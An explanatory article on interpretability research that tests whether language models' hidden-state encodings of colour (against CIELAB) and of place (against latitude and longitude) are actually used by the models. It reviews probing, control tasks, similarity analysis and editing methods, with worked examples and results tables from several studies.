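# Testing whether a language model's colour and distance representations are meaningful to the model itself

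## How colour and distance are read from a model's hidden states

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers for every word, called hidden states, which researchers study to find out what information they carry. Colour and geographical location are popular test cases because both have a known, exact layout. Even when a model is trained only on text, its hidden states for colour words and city names share some of the layout of colour space and of the map.

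Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a good picture of this. They put English colour names into a stock sentence, ran each sentence through a model made by OpenAI, and collected the 3,072 numbers that came back. Then they compressed each list to three numbers, so that they could plot it as a point. The points fell roughly on a loop, and going round it the colours ran red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red, which is the order of the ordinary colour wheel. (This was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search and writes nothing itself. The same question arises for models that do write.)

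The colour wheel that viewers see in the plot depends partly on their already knowing what a colour wheel is, and on the researchers' choice of compression and dot colours. The plot doesn't show whether anything inside the model depends on the loop, or whether distorting the loop would cause the model to make mistakes about colour. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces similar shapes, such as a circle of months, to regularities in how often words occur together. That would explain how a loop gets into a model, but not what, if anything, the loop does there.

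### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A word such as "photoperiodism" may be split into several tokens, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models. Each token starts as a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) studied models with 26 to 42 layers.

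Every layer computes two updates and adds them to the list. The attention step brings in information from other tokens in the text. A small network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then reworks each token's list separately. In symbols,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the list after the attention update. The list $h_\ell$ that the model holds for a token at layer $\ell$ is that token's hidden state. Because layers add to the list and do not start it afresh, information from an early layer can persist through many later ones, including layers that make no use of it.

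After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by converting the hidden state of the most recent token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For "A ripe banana is usually", most of the probability should go to "yellow". Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, without directly requiring it to represent colours or coordinates.

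A model produces a hidden state for each token at each layer, so researchers must choose which ones will represent a name before comparing them with colour or geography. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, saved the hidden state at the last token of each place name, at every layer. Their models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Los" is computed without "Angeles". In one set-up, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, put every colour term into the same three sentence frames, one of the type "the skirt is red", with a range of objects. They then averaged the hidden states to reduce the influence of any one sentence. Loyola and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a colour description because they had found that the last token alone gave unstable results.

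### The two yardsticks

The usual measure for colour is CIELAB, a space that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. It gives each colour three coordinates. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a\* axis runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b\* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The space was designed so that the straight-line distance between two colours approximates the difference people see between them. Loyola and colleagues put the smallest noticeable difference at about 2.3 units under controlled conditions. The approximation is better for small differences than for large ones, and it is poor among the blues.

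For places the yardstick is latitude and longitude, and the distance that goes with them is the great-circle distance, the shortest path along the Earth's surface. For two places with latitudes $\varphi_1, \varphi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$ it is

$$d = R \arccos\big(\sin\varphi_1 \sin\varphi_2 + \cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \cos(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\big),$$

with $R$ about 6,371 km. Coordinates and distances can come apart. A degree of longitude covers 111 km at the equator and half that at 60 degrees north, and two islands at longitudes 179 and −179 differ by 358 on paper but lie only two degrees apart. Hue, as an angle on the colour wheel, has the same seam where 360 meets 0.

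Metric structure is the pattern of distances among the items. Hidden states can place items in the right order, with the right neighbours, but at the wrong distances. For example, *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a hue circle on which the greens bunch tightly together.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that the researcher trains to predict a property, such as hue or latitude, from hidden states. Gurnee and Tegmark used a linear one. They put the hidden states of $n$ place names into a table $A$, with one row per place, and the true latitudes and longitudes into a table $Y$ with two columns. The probe is the table of weights $W$ that minimises

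$$\|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2.$$

The left-hand term is the total squared error of the predictions $AW$. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights times a constant $\lambda$, which the researcher tunes by testing on data left out of the fit. The penalty is needed because a hidden state in the larger models has up to 8,192 numbers, and a regression with more weights than examples can usually reproduce any labels, even random ones. Penalising large weights favours patterns that many places share.

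For colour, $Y$ has three columns, one per CIELAB axis. Abdou and colleagues fitted such a probe to the 330 colour samples (chips) in a standard chart. They penalised the absolute size of the weights, which tends to make many of them exactly zero, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark penalised the squares. The probe's input row for each chip was a weighted average of the hidden states for the names that 51 people gave it.

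Researchers test the probe on items held back from its training. A common score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. If the probe does well, the property is decodable at that layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that researchers train the probe separately, after the model. The probe's weights, $W$, are the researcher's addition, and the model runs just as well without them.

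A good score may also reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. The standard check for this comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the score on the real labels minus the score on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe, with an extra layer, got 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The flexible probe could learn almost any labelling of those words, so its 97.3 is much weaker evidence about the model than the linear probe's 97.2.

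With coordinates in place of categories, the control task shuffles the yardstick. Abdou and colleagues gave each chip some other chip's CIELAB code, averaged over ten such reshufflings, and subtracted the explained variance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets of its location probes in the same way but reports a ratio for regression,

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}},$$

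so a probe that misses by 500 km on the true map and by 2,000 km on a scrambled one would score 0.75.

Comparing a probe with one trained on shuffled labels is less informative for maps than for grammar. Memorising a word helps in Hewitt and Liang's control task because the same word appears again in the test. If each city appears only once, in either training or the test, memorising it doesn't help, and the shuffled score mostly measures how well blind guessing does.

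### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, doesn't require training any weights. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes its three steps: recording the pattern of activity for each item, computing a table of how different each pair of patterns is, and correlating that table with another one, here the table from the yardstick.

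The calculation can be done by hand with three colours. Rounded CIELAB coordinates are (53, 80, 67) for a pure screen red, (75, 24, 79) for orange and (32, 79, −108) for blue. Red and orange differ by 22, 56 and 12 along the three axes, so the distance between them is √(22² + 56² + 12²), or about 61. Suppose a toy model's hidden states have only two numbers each, with red at (0, 0), orange at (3, 4) and blue at (−12, −5). The distances are as follows.

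| Pair | CIELAB distance | Hidden-state distance |
|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 61 | 5 |
| red–blue | 176 | 13 |
| orange–blue | 200 | 17.5 |

The ordinary correlation between the two columns is 0.98. Abdou and colleagues used a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which depends only on order. It is the number of pairs of rows that are in the same order in both columns, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here all three pairs are in the same order, so τ is 1. If the 13 and the 17.5 were swapped, two pairs would be in the same order and one would not, and τ would fall to 1/3.

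Three colours are too few to prove anything, because one of the six ways to assign three names to three hidden states gives a perfect τ by chance. Abdou and colleagues compare 18 colour terms, which give 153 pairs, so a perfect τ is much less likely to occur by chance.

Rotating all the hidden states together, or doubling them, doesn't change the correlation, so there is no need to work out which direction in the model corresponds to a\* or b\*. However, every number in a hidden state contributes to its distance from the others. "Orange" is also a fruit, so whatever the model computes about fruit affects the distances in the table too. A probe can use only the few directions that help its predictions, so the two methods can disagree about the same hidden states.

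Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain-imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger in which colours could be decoded from V1, an early visual area, although its activity patterns were not arranged like perceptual colour space. The patterns in V4, a later area, did follow that arrangement. Loyola and colleagues use centred kernel alignment, a close relative of this method, to compare language models with CIELAB layer by layer.

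### Edits

Probes and distance tables don't affect the model's run. In an edit, a researcher changes hidden states while the model is running to see how the output changes. For example, suppose a hidden state is $h = (3, 4)$ and the researcher suspects that the direction $v = (1, 0)$ tracks how yellow, as opposed to blue, a thing is.

Steering adds the direction $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the hidden state $h$, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$. When $\alpha = 2$, the state becomes (5, 4). The direction can come from a probe's weights, or it can be the average hidden state over one set of prompts (such as prompts about yellow things) minus the average over another (such as prompts about blue things).

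Ablation removes something. To remove a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v,$$

which leaves (0, 4). It is also possible to ablate a whole component of the model, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average.

Patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different input. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about a lemon, copies the hidden state at the word "lemon", and puts it in place of the one for "plum" in a second run, where the later layers then compute as usual. The effect size is how much an output score, such as the probability of "purple", changes between the normal and patched runs. The copied state is at least one that the model produced from real text, whereas steering with a large $\alpha$ can create states that no text would produce.

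### Three different claims

If a probe recovers the latitude of cities from hidden states with high selectivity, the researcher can claim only that latitude is decodable. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that a model encodes a property, but not as evidence that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark give the same caution about their own regression formula, and Loyola and colleagues leave patching and ablation of colour to future work.

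Showing that the model uses latitude requires editing its hidden states, or an equivalent test. If removing the latitude direction worsens the model's output more than removing a random direction does, later layers were probably depending on the latitude direction.

Even if editing a direction changes the model's output, the model may not be using that direction as latitude. The edit might only stop the model from mentioning snow in text about Oslo. The model would then be using the direction as a hint about the weather, and a crude split between cold and warm places would serve just as well. If the model uses the information as location, its answers have to follow the geometry. Moving Oslo's hidden state to where Rome's neighbours are should shorten the distance the model gives from Oslo to Naples and lengthen the distance it gives to Stockholm, each by roughly the amount expected from the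 map. Similarly, shifting a hidden state from orange towards red should change which other colours the model treats as close, and how close. Getting the model to write "red" instead of "orange" is not enough, since a list of colour names with no distances among them would allow the same swap.

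## What the readouts found for colour and for location

### Eighteen colour words

Most later work on colour in language models builds on the 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in blanked-out words, and ELECTRA learns to spot words that another program has swapped in. The 51 people who named the 330 colour chips with single words used 122 different words. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common, from "red" and "black" to "lavender" and "aqua".

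For their similarity analysis, they represented each word as one point in colour space by averaging the CIELAB coordinates of all the chips that people had called by that word. When the words appeared in stock sentences, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with CIELAB was 0.24 for BERT's best layer and 0.23 for ELECTRA's. RoBERTa's best layer reached 0.33 when it processed each word alone, but the average over layers in that set-up was close to zero.

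A τ of 0.24 is modest. It means that, for two random pairs of colours, the model's vectors (its lists of numbers for the words) and CIELAB agree roughly 62 per cent of the time on which pair is more alike, where chance would give 50. The agreement is probably not luck, since it stopped being significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours among the words. It is some evidence for colour families but very little for metric structure. BERT's vector for "violet" has purple, lavender, pink and orange among its nearest neighbours and aqua, olive, black and grey among the furthest, much as in CIELAB, but within such clusters the order of the distances did not match consistently.

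Abdou and colleagues ran the same tests on two much simpler sources of word vectors. One is a count of which words turn up within one, two or three words of each colour term in a large collection of web pages. They converted the counts to pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each occurs at all. The value is positive for words that keep company more than their separate frequencies would predict. The other source is fastText, a program that learns one fixed vector per word from the words around it. "Orange" has the same fastText vector in a sentence about paint as in one about juice.

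| Source of the word vectors | Rank correlation (τ) | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, three window sizes | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT-mini (4 layers) | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| BERT-base (12 layers) | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| BERT-large | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The BERT and ELECTRA rows give the best layer's score for words in stock sentences. This favours them slightly, because fastText has only one score. Averaged over layers, the rank correlations were 0.19 for BERT-large, 0.16 for ELECTRA and 0.14 for RoBERTa, all below fastText's 0.23. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large-scale training captures the layout of colour markedly better than simple word statistics do. The similarity results support that conclusion when the models are compared with raw counts, but hardly when they are compared with fastText.

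Colour words fitted better if they describe many different kinds of thing, and worse if they often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" or "Black Death". Words that often appear in statements like "the banana is yellow" fitted no better than others. Two models also trained on images or video did about as well as the text-only ones. These results suggest that the layout comes more from how people generally use colour words than from sentences that state what colour things are.

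### Human naming in the probe's input

The selectivity column looks far more impressive than the correlations, but its weakness is that the probe's inputs include human colour naming as well as the model's vectors. The probe has to predict the colours of 330 chips, and the model has vectors for only 18 words, so each chip's input is an average of word vectors, weighted by how people named the chip.

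Let $P$ be a table with 330 rows and 18 columns, in which $p_{ik}$ is the share of people who called chip $i$ by word $k$. Let $E$ be the table of the model's word vectors, with 18 rows. The probe's input is $X = PE$, so its predictions are

$$XW = P\,(EW).$$

$EW$ has 18 rows and three columns, giving one CIELAB colour per word. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers each, so 18 of them are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If so, for any 18 colours there is a $W$ that makes $EW$ equal to them. The probe can therefore assign "green" and "blue" whatever colours reduce its error, regardless of the model's vectors for those words. The rest of the prediction comes from $P$, which is derived from people.

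Suppose 30 of 51 people call a chip green and 21 call it blue, and the probe has learned a b\* value (the blue–yellow axis) of 30 for "green" and −35 for "blue". Its prediction for the chip is (30 × 30 − 21 × 35) / 51, or about 3. For a chip with the votes reversed, it is about −8. The prediction moves towards blue as more people call the chip blue, and it would do so even if the vectors for "green" and "blue" were random numbers.

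Neither of the usual safeguards, held-out data and a control task, shows whether the link between words and colours came from the model or from training the probe. Abdou and colleagues tested the probe on held-out chips, but the same 18 words name those chips too, so the probe has already assigned the words their colours. Shuffling the CIELAB codes for the control task breaks the link between human naming and colour as well as any link between the model and colour. Random word vectors would therefore do well on the real task and fail the control task, which would give them high selectivity.

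The results fit this explanation. Selectivity stays between 0.70 and 0.78 for everything in the table, from word counts to ELECTRA, while the rank correlations vary threefold. The probe also did worse on chips that people mostly call green or blue. Those two names cover large stretches of the chart, and any two chips that everyone calls "green" have identical input vectors, so the probe has to give them the same colour. But the word vectors must matter somewhat, because BERT-mini's average over layers was only 0.58. One likely reason is the penalty on large weights. If a layer's vectors for the 18 words are nearly alike, the probe needs large weights to tell them apart. The gap between 0.72 for fastText and 0.78 for ELECTRA could be due to the same penalty, or to real information about colour.

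A direct check would be to replace the 18 word vectors with random ones, keep the naming weights and refit the probe. Abdou and colleagues do not report this baseline, and no later study seems to either. Loyola and colleagues (2026) report that random baselines score near zero, but in a similarity analysis, which has no naming weights.

The rank correlations of Abdou and colleagues avoid the objection for the same reason. Human naming only helps determine each word's position in CIELAB, and the model's side of the comparison consists only of the model's own vectors. Random vectors would give a τ of about zero. So although the 0.76 is more striking, the 0.24 is better evidence that models contain some of the layout of colour.

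### Freer descriptions and newer models

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, used much messier language. They took 953,522 colours and descriptions from a website where anyone can name a colour, with entries such as "mustard taxi yellow" and "mathematically perfect purple". Each description had its own vector, so they did not average over human names. They scored the descriptions for subjectivity and concreteness. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and T5 (another model of the same generation), with fastText as the baseline.

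The fit to colour space was low overall and fell as the descriptions became more subjective. For BERT, the probe's average score was about 0.40 on descriptions that contain a colour word and 0.38 on the rest. FastText was again competitive. The drop from 0.76 to 0.40 could be the effect of taking human naming out of the input, but the descriptions are also much harder, and each records one person's idea of a colour. These results can't separate the two causes.

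A smaller but more telling result in the same study comes from three groups of yellow descriptions that Loyola and colleagues picked out, relating to taxis, the sun and bananas. Separate probes scored 0.53, 0.81 and 0.74 on these groups, but a single probe for all three scored only 0.45. If the models mapped all these descriptions into one yellow region, a single probe should have done nearly as well as three. Yet the same models were good at choosing the right comparative, such as "darker", to go between two descriptions, so a poor fit to CIELAB does not necessarily mean poor answers about colour.

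The main source for newer text models is the 2026 study by Loyola and colleagues, which covers Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Its similarity score runs from 0 for unrelated layouts to 1 for identical ones. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26 and the last layers between 0.08 and 0.17. In Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the averaged vectors resembled colour space most closely at layer 0, which holds the tokens' starting vectors before any attention or MLP step. At that layer, the averaged vectors are in effect fixed word vectors like fastText's.

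The resemblance to CIELAB came mostly from basic colour words. It peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions with a basic term, such as "bright red", and at 0.07 to 0.10 for those without one, such as "dull teal". The layouts for different languages also resembled one another (about 0.6 to 0.7 at layer 0) much more than they resembled CIELAB. The study concludes that the models have learned how languages name colours, not how colours look.

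The same study also reports what it calls functional evidence. A probe that sorts colours into warm and cool was right 96.7 per cent of the time at layer 6 of Mistral, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and accuracy tended to be higher in layers that resemble CIELAB more. But this is another probe, so it only measures decodability again. Sorting warm from cool also requires only dividing the hue circle in two, without any distances between colours. The link between resemblance and accuracy is inconsistent too, as 12.5 per cent of the 120 correlations the study computed were significant.

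*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) reports a clearer circle. Singh and Chopra compared hidden states from two Llama-3 models, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B with people's judgements of how similar colours are. In the early-middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the colours formed a ring much like the human colour wheel, but the ring weakened in later layers. In Qwen-3-4B, the match with human judgements recovered briefly in the deeper layers before fading again.

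However, the prompts named each colour by its hex code, as in "The description of color given as #9B081A", and a hex code is already a set of colour coordinates. The pairs 9B, 08 and 1A stand for 155 units of red, 8 of green and 26 of blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. A model that keeps similar numbers close together would produce something like a colour wheel from the digits alone, without having learned anything about colour from ordinary language. The models do connect the codes with words, since they continued this prompt with phrases like "dark red" and "maroon", so the ring may not come from the digits alone. Testing the models on number triples that don't stand for colours would help to separate the effect of the digits from that of colour knowledge. Singh and Chopra themselves warn against taking the match as evidence of human-like perception.

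### Places in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark used far more data, with 39,585 places from around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings. Each had a Wikipedia article with at least 5,000 views in three years. They added 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They tested Meta's Llama-2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and a family of smaller models called Pythia.

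Linear probes on the three Llama-2 models predicted the locations of held-out places with an R² of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91 for the world, 0.80 to 0.86 for the United States, and 0.22 to 0.36 for New York. A more flexible probe added at most 0.02 to the world scores. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name barely changed the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them noticeably.

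Gurnee and Tegmark identified one way such scores could mislead. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country, such as "is in France" or "is in Peru", with no geometric relation between them. A probe could assign each direction the latitude and longitude of its country's centre and locate nearly every place quite well. The probe would then have learned the map from the labels, while the model represented only which country each place is in.

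To test for this, they trained probes with one whole country left out and then asked for the positions of places in that country. They measured error by rank. The error for Lyon, for example, is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than guessing. In a separate test, leaving out a whole type of place, such as natural landmarks, raised it only from 0.11 to 0.15.

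When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the predictions for its places tended to lie in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe has to learn to convert into degrees. They admit that a hierarchy of categories could give the same result. If the model has directions for "Scandinavian" or "West African", a probe trained without Norway can still put Oslo near Stockholm.

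### The "space neurons"

The study's strongest evidence comes from single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP layer. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some that track location fairly well across cities, landmarks and other kinds of place. Nobody trained these neurons on coordinates, so the objection that the probe learned the map from its labels applies less to them.

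They then set the activity of two space neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model to zero while it processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten words whose prediction worsened most for each neuron. For one neuron, the word was usually "Europe" or a similar region. In a passage calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its previous value. For the other neuron, all ten passages were about climate, including average temperatures, the dry season and codes for tropical climates.

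These edits show that the model uses the neurons for something, but it is much less clear that it uses them to represent location. Naming the right continent requires only a category, not distances, and the second neuron could just as well track climate. Gurnee and Tegmark list only the worst-affected passages and don't compare the results with zeroing other neurons. They ran a finer edit on a neuron for time, holding it at a series of values and watching how the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out changed. They compared this neuron with nine random ones, but they report no such test for space.

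They call the neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses spatial features. They are much more careful about the probes, writing that good performance "does not imply that the model actually uses these representations".

### Maps from word statistics

Researchers were extracting maps from text well before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied latent semantic analysis to newspaper text. This method gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar passages. They arranged the 50 largest cities in the United States as points, placing cities with similar vectors close together, and the positions correlated with the real longitudes and latitudes. A simple count of which city names appear together gave the same result. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) used the same method to recover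 the layout of the fictional Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*.

Gatti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the earlier text maps gave only relative positions. Nothing in them distinguished latitude from longitude, or a map from its mirror image. A linear probe avoids this problem because its training labels specify which direction is north.

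Karkada and colleagues have worked out why word statistics should produce maps that a linear probe can read. Suppose that how often two place names occur together depends, apart from how common each name is, only on the distance $d_{ij}$ between the places:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(d_{ij}).$$

They prove that, for evenly spaced places, word vectors learned from these statistics are made up of waves across the map. The slowest waves have the largest amplitude. The slowest might rise and fall once from coast to coast, the next twice, and so on. They found similar slow waves for the 48 contiguous US states in their theoretical model, in ordinary word vectors and inside large language models.

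A linear probe can add such waves together to approximate a coordinate, which changes linearly across the map. For a two-dimensional map, the squared error with $r$ waves shrinks roughly as $r^{-1/2}$, so four times as many waves roughly halve it. A linear probe should therefore find latitude and longitude in almost any vectors that reflect which place names occur together.

Mentions of two places together may not be necessary. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons. They suggest that the same holds for geography, where many other words vary from region to region.

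*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the Llama-2 result. It repeated the probing on Gurnee and Tegmark's own world places, using fixed word vectors instead of hidden states. An older paper, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, had found that small language models were no better than word vectors at predicting where cities are. Gurnee and Tegmark had set that finding aside because it came from small models and few cities. The new test removes the objection about few cities and part of the objection about small models.

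Barenholtz used three kinds of vector. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, and a name like "Caspian Sea" gets the average of its words. Wikipedia2Vec has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so the Paris in France and the Paris in Texas don't share one. The third kind was hidden states from Pythia and Llama-2. These are the scores on places for which all of them have a vector:

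| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Fixed vectors for the words in place names can predict about half the variation in where the places are. One clue is that the names of places further east have GloVe vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities such as Purdue.

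The article vectors do as well as Pythia on R², but their typical error is twice as large, so similar R² scores can conceal a large difference in error. Barenholtz acknowledges that the vectors also have an unfair advantage. Each one is already tied to the right place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name, and the vectors were learned from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the list of places. Still, they show that fixed word associations can be enough for an R² of 0.79.

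Llama-2's large lead over GloVe comes from the model's processing, since its scores at layer 0 were only slightly better than GloVe's. But most of what the later layers add seems to be knowledge of which country a place is in. Barenholtz calculated that always answering with the average position of the correct country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, both higher than Llama-2's. Gurnee and Tegmark had worried about this kind of list of countries, and it would score higher than any probe they trained.

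So R² on a world map is a poor test of whether a model has more than such a list. A better test is whether a probe orders places correctly within each country, and the ordinary probes do this badly, as the table shows. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything that a linear formula could predict from the country. R² fell to about zero, as expected, but a new probe trained on what was left ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The ordinary probe reached only 0.36 and 0.24, presumably because it mostly fits the differences between countries. When Barenholtz also removed what the hidden states share with fixed word vectors, the new probe's correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

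This is probably the best readout evidence that Llama-2 represents geography in finer detail than a list of countries, and that much of that detail is beyond what a linear probe can recover from fixed vectors. The representation could still be a longer list, made up of provinces and regions.

The map results were worse when whole continents were left out of the training data. With every kind of vector, the probe did worse than guessing the missing places' average position, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude in Llama-2. When the Americas were missing, the typical longitude error was about 150 degrees, most of the way to the other side of the globe. Longitude is a somewhat unfair test, because it jumps from 180 to −180 in the Pacific and the other continents provide few large negative values for training. Latitude has no such jump, so a probe trained on four continents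 should have worked on the fifth if one straight north–south direction ran through the model's hidden states for all of them.

The comparison undermines the argument that a high score on held-out places shows a representation of the world beyond word associations, since probes on fixed vectors can reach much of that score. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models have no internal map, and the results don't require that conclusion, because a model may get its map from word statistics. Llama-2's later layers could use the encoded positions to work out a distance or a direction, which GloVe can't do, but a probe's score is the same whether or not those layers use them.

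## Why a successful readout does not show that the model uses the information

When a language model processes the word "Oslo", it computes a hidden state that both a probe and the model's later layers can take as input. The researcher fits the probe's weights so that its output matches a table of latitudes, while the later layers' weights come from training on text. If the probe does well, at least one set of weights can turn these hidden states into latitudes. But the probe's score does not constrain the weights of the later layers, which might extract latitude, only a rough split between cold and warm countries, or nothing at all from the part of the hidden state that the probe uses.

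Whether the model uses the information depends on what it would have written if the hidden state had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Fitting a probe never changes a hidden state, so it can't measure this.

If a linear probe can recover latitude from a hidden state, latitude would be easy for the model to use, but training need not have produced a neuron that uses it. According to Belinkov, some early work nevertheless took linear probes to reveal the features a model uses. There is a reasonable case for trusting linear probes more than flexible ones. Each neuron in an MLP layer begins by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, which is roughly what a linear probe does. A neuron in the next layer could therefore recover latitude in one step, whereas a flexible probe may perform a long calculation that no part of the model performs.

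Another option is to define meaning by what an outside observer can predict. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen, 2021) takes this approach. Allen trained a network to choose which chess piece to move, then trained other networks, called observer models, to predict facts about the board from the first network's neurons. On Allen's definition, a group of neurons denotes a fact if an observer model can predict the fact from them with performance above some threshold. This definition is precise, but it does not depend on what the chess network does with those neurons. If the threshold is low, even a poor observer model can meet it. The linear observer model, for example, was right about whether White had the stronger pieces 77 per cent of the time, but answering "yes" every time would have been right on 76 per cent of the boards.

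### A model with two numbers

Suppose a toy model's hidden state for a colour word has only two numbers. The first, $u$, is hue: 1 for yellow words and −1 for blue ones. The second, $f$, is frequency: 1 for common words and −1 for rare ones. The rest of the model computes one score, for how likely the word is to come next:

$$s = 0 \cdot u + 1 \cdot f.$$

A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers hue without error. With enough words, the same probe would fail on shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be high. Yet the model doesn't use hue, since turning a rare yellow word into a blue one changes its hidden state from (1, −1) to (−1, −1) but leaves the score at −1.

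The natural next step is to ablate the probe's direction and see whether the output gets worse. This can go wrong when hue and frequency are correlated. Take eight words, in which three of the four yellow words are common and three of the four blue ones are rare. The average hidden state is (1, 0.5) for yellow and (−1, −0.5) for blue. Subtracting one average from the other, a standard way to find a direction, gives $v = (2, 1)$. This works perfectly as a probe, because $h \cdot v$ is positive for every yellow word and negative for every blue one. Ablating it has these effects:

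| Words | Before | After | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 common yellow | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 rare yellow | (1, −1) | (0.6, −1.2) | −1 | −1.2 |
| 1 common blue | (−1, 1) | (−0.6, 1.2) | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 rare blue | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) | −1 | −0.4 |

Every score is now wrong, entirely because part of $v$ lies along frequency. Ablating (1, 0) would have changed no score. A researcher who saw the wrong scores could easily make the mistake of concluding that the model had been using hue. The edit has even created a dependence on hue, since a common blue word now scores 1.2 and a common yellow one 0.4.

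Comparing the result with that of removing a random direction might not expose the mistake. In a real hidden state with thousands of numbers, removing a random direction would barely change frequency and so would do almost no harm, which would make the hue direction look important. A least-squares probe would avoid the problem in this example because $u$ gives hue exactly, so the probe would put all its weight on $u$. If $u$ were noisy, however, the probe would also put weight on frequency, which helps predict hue.

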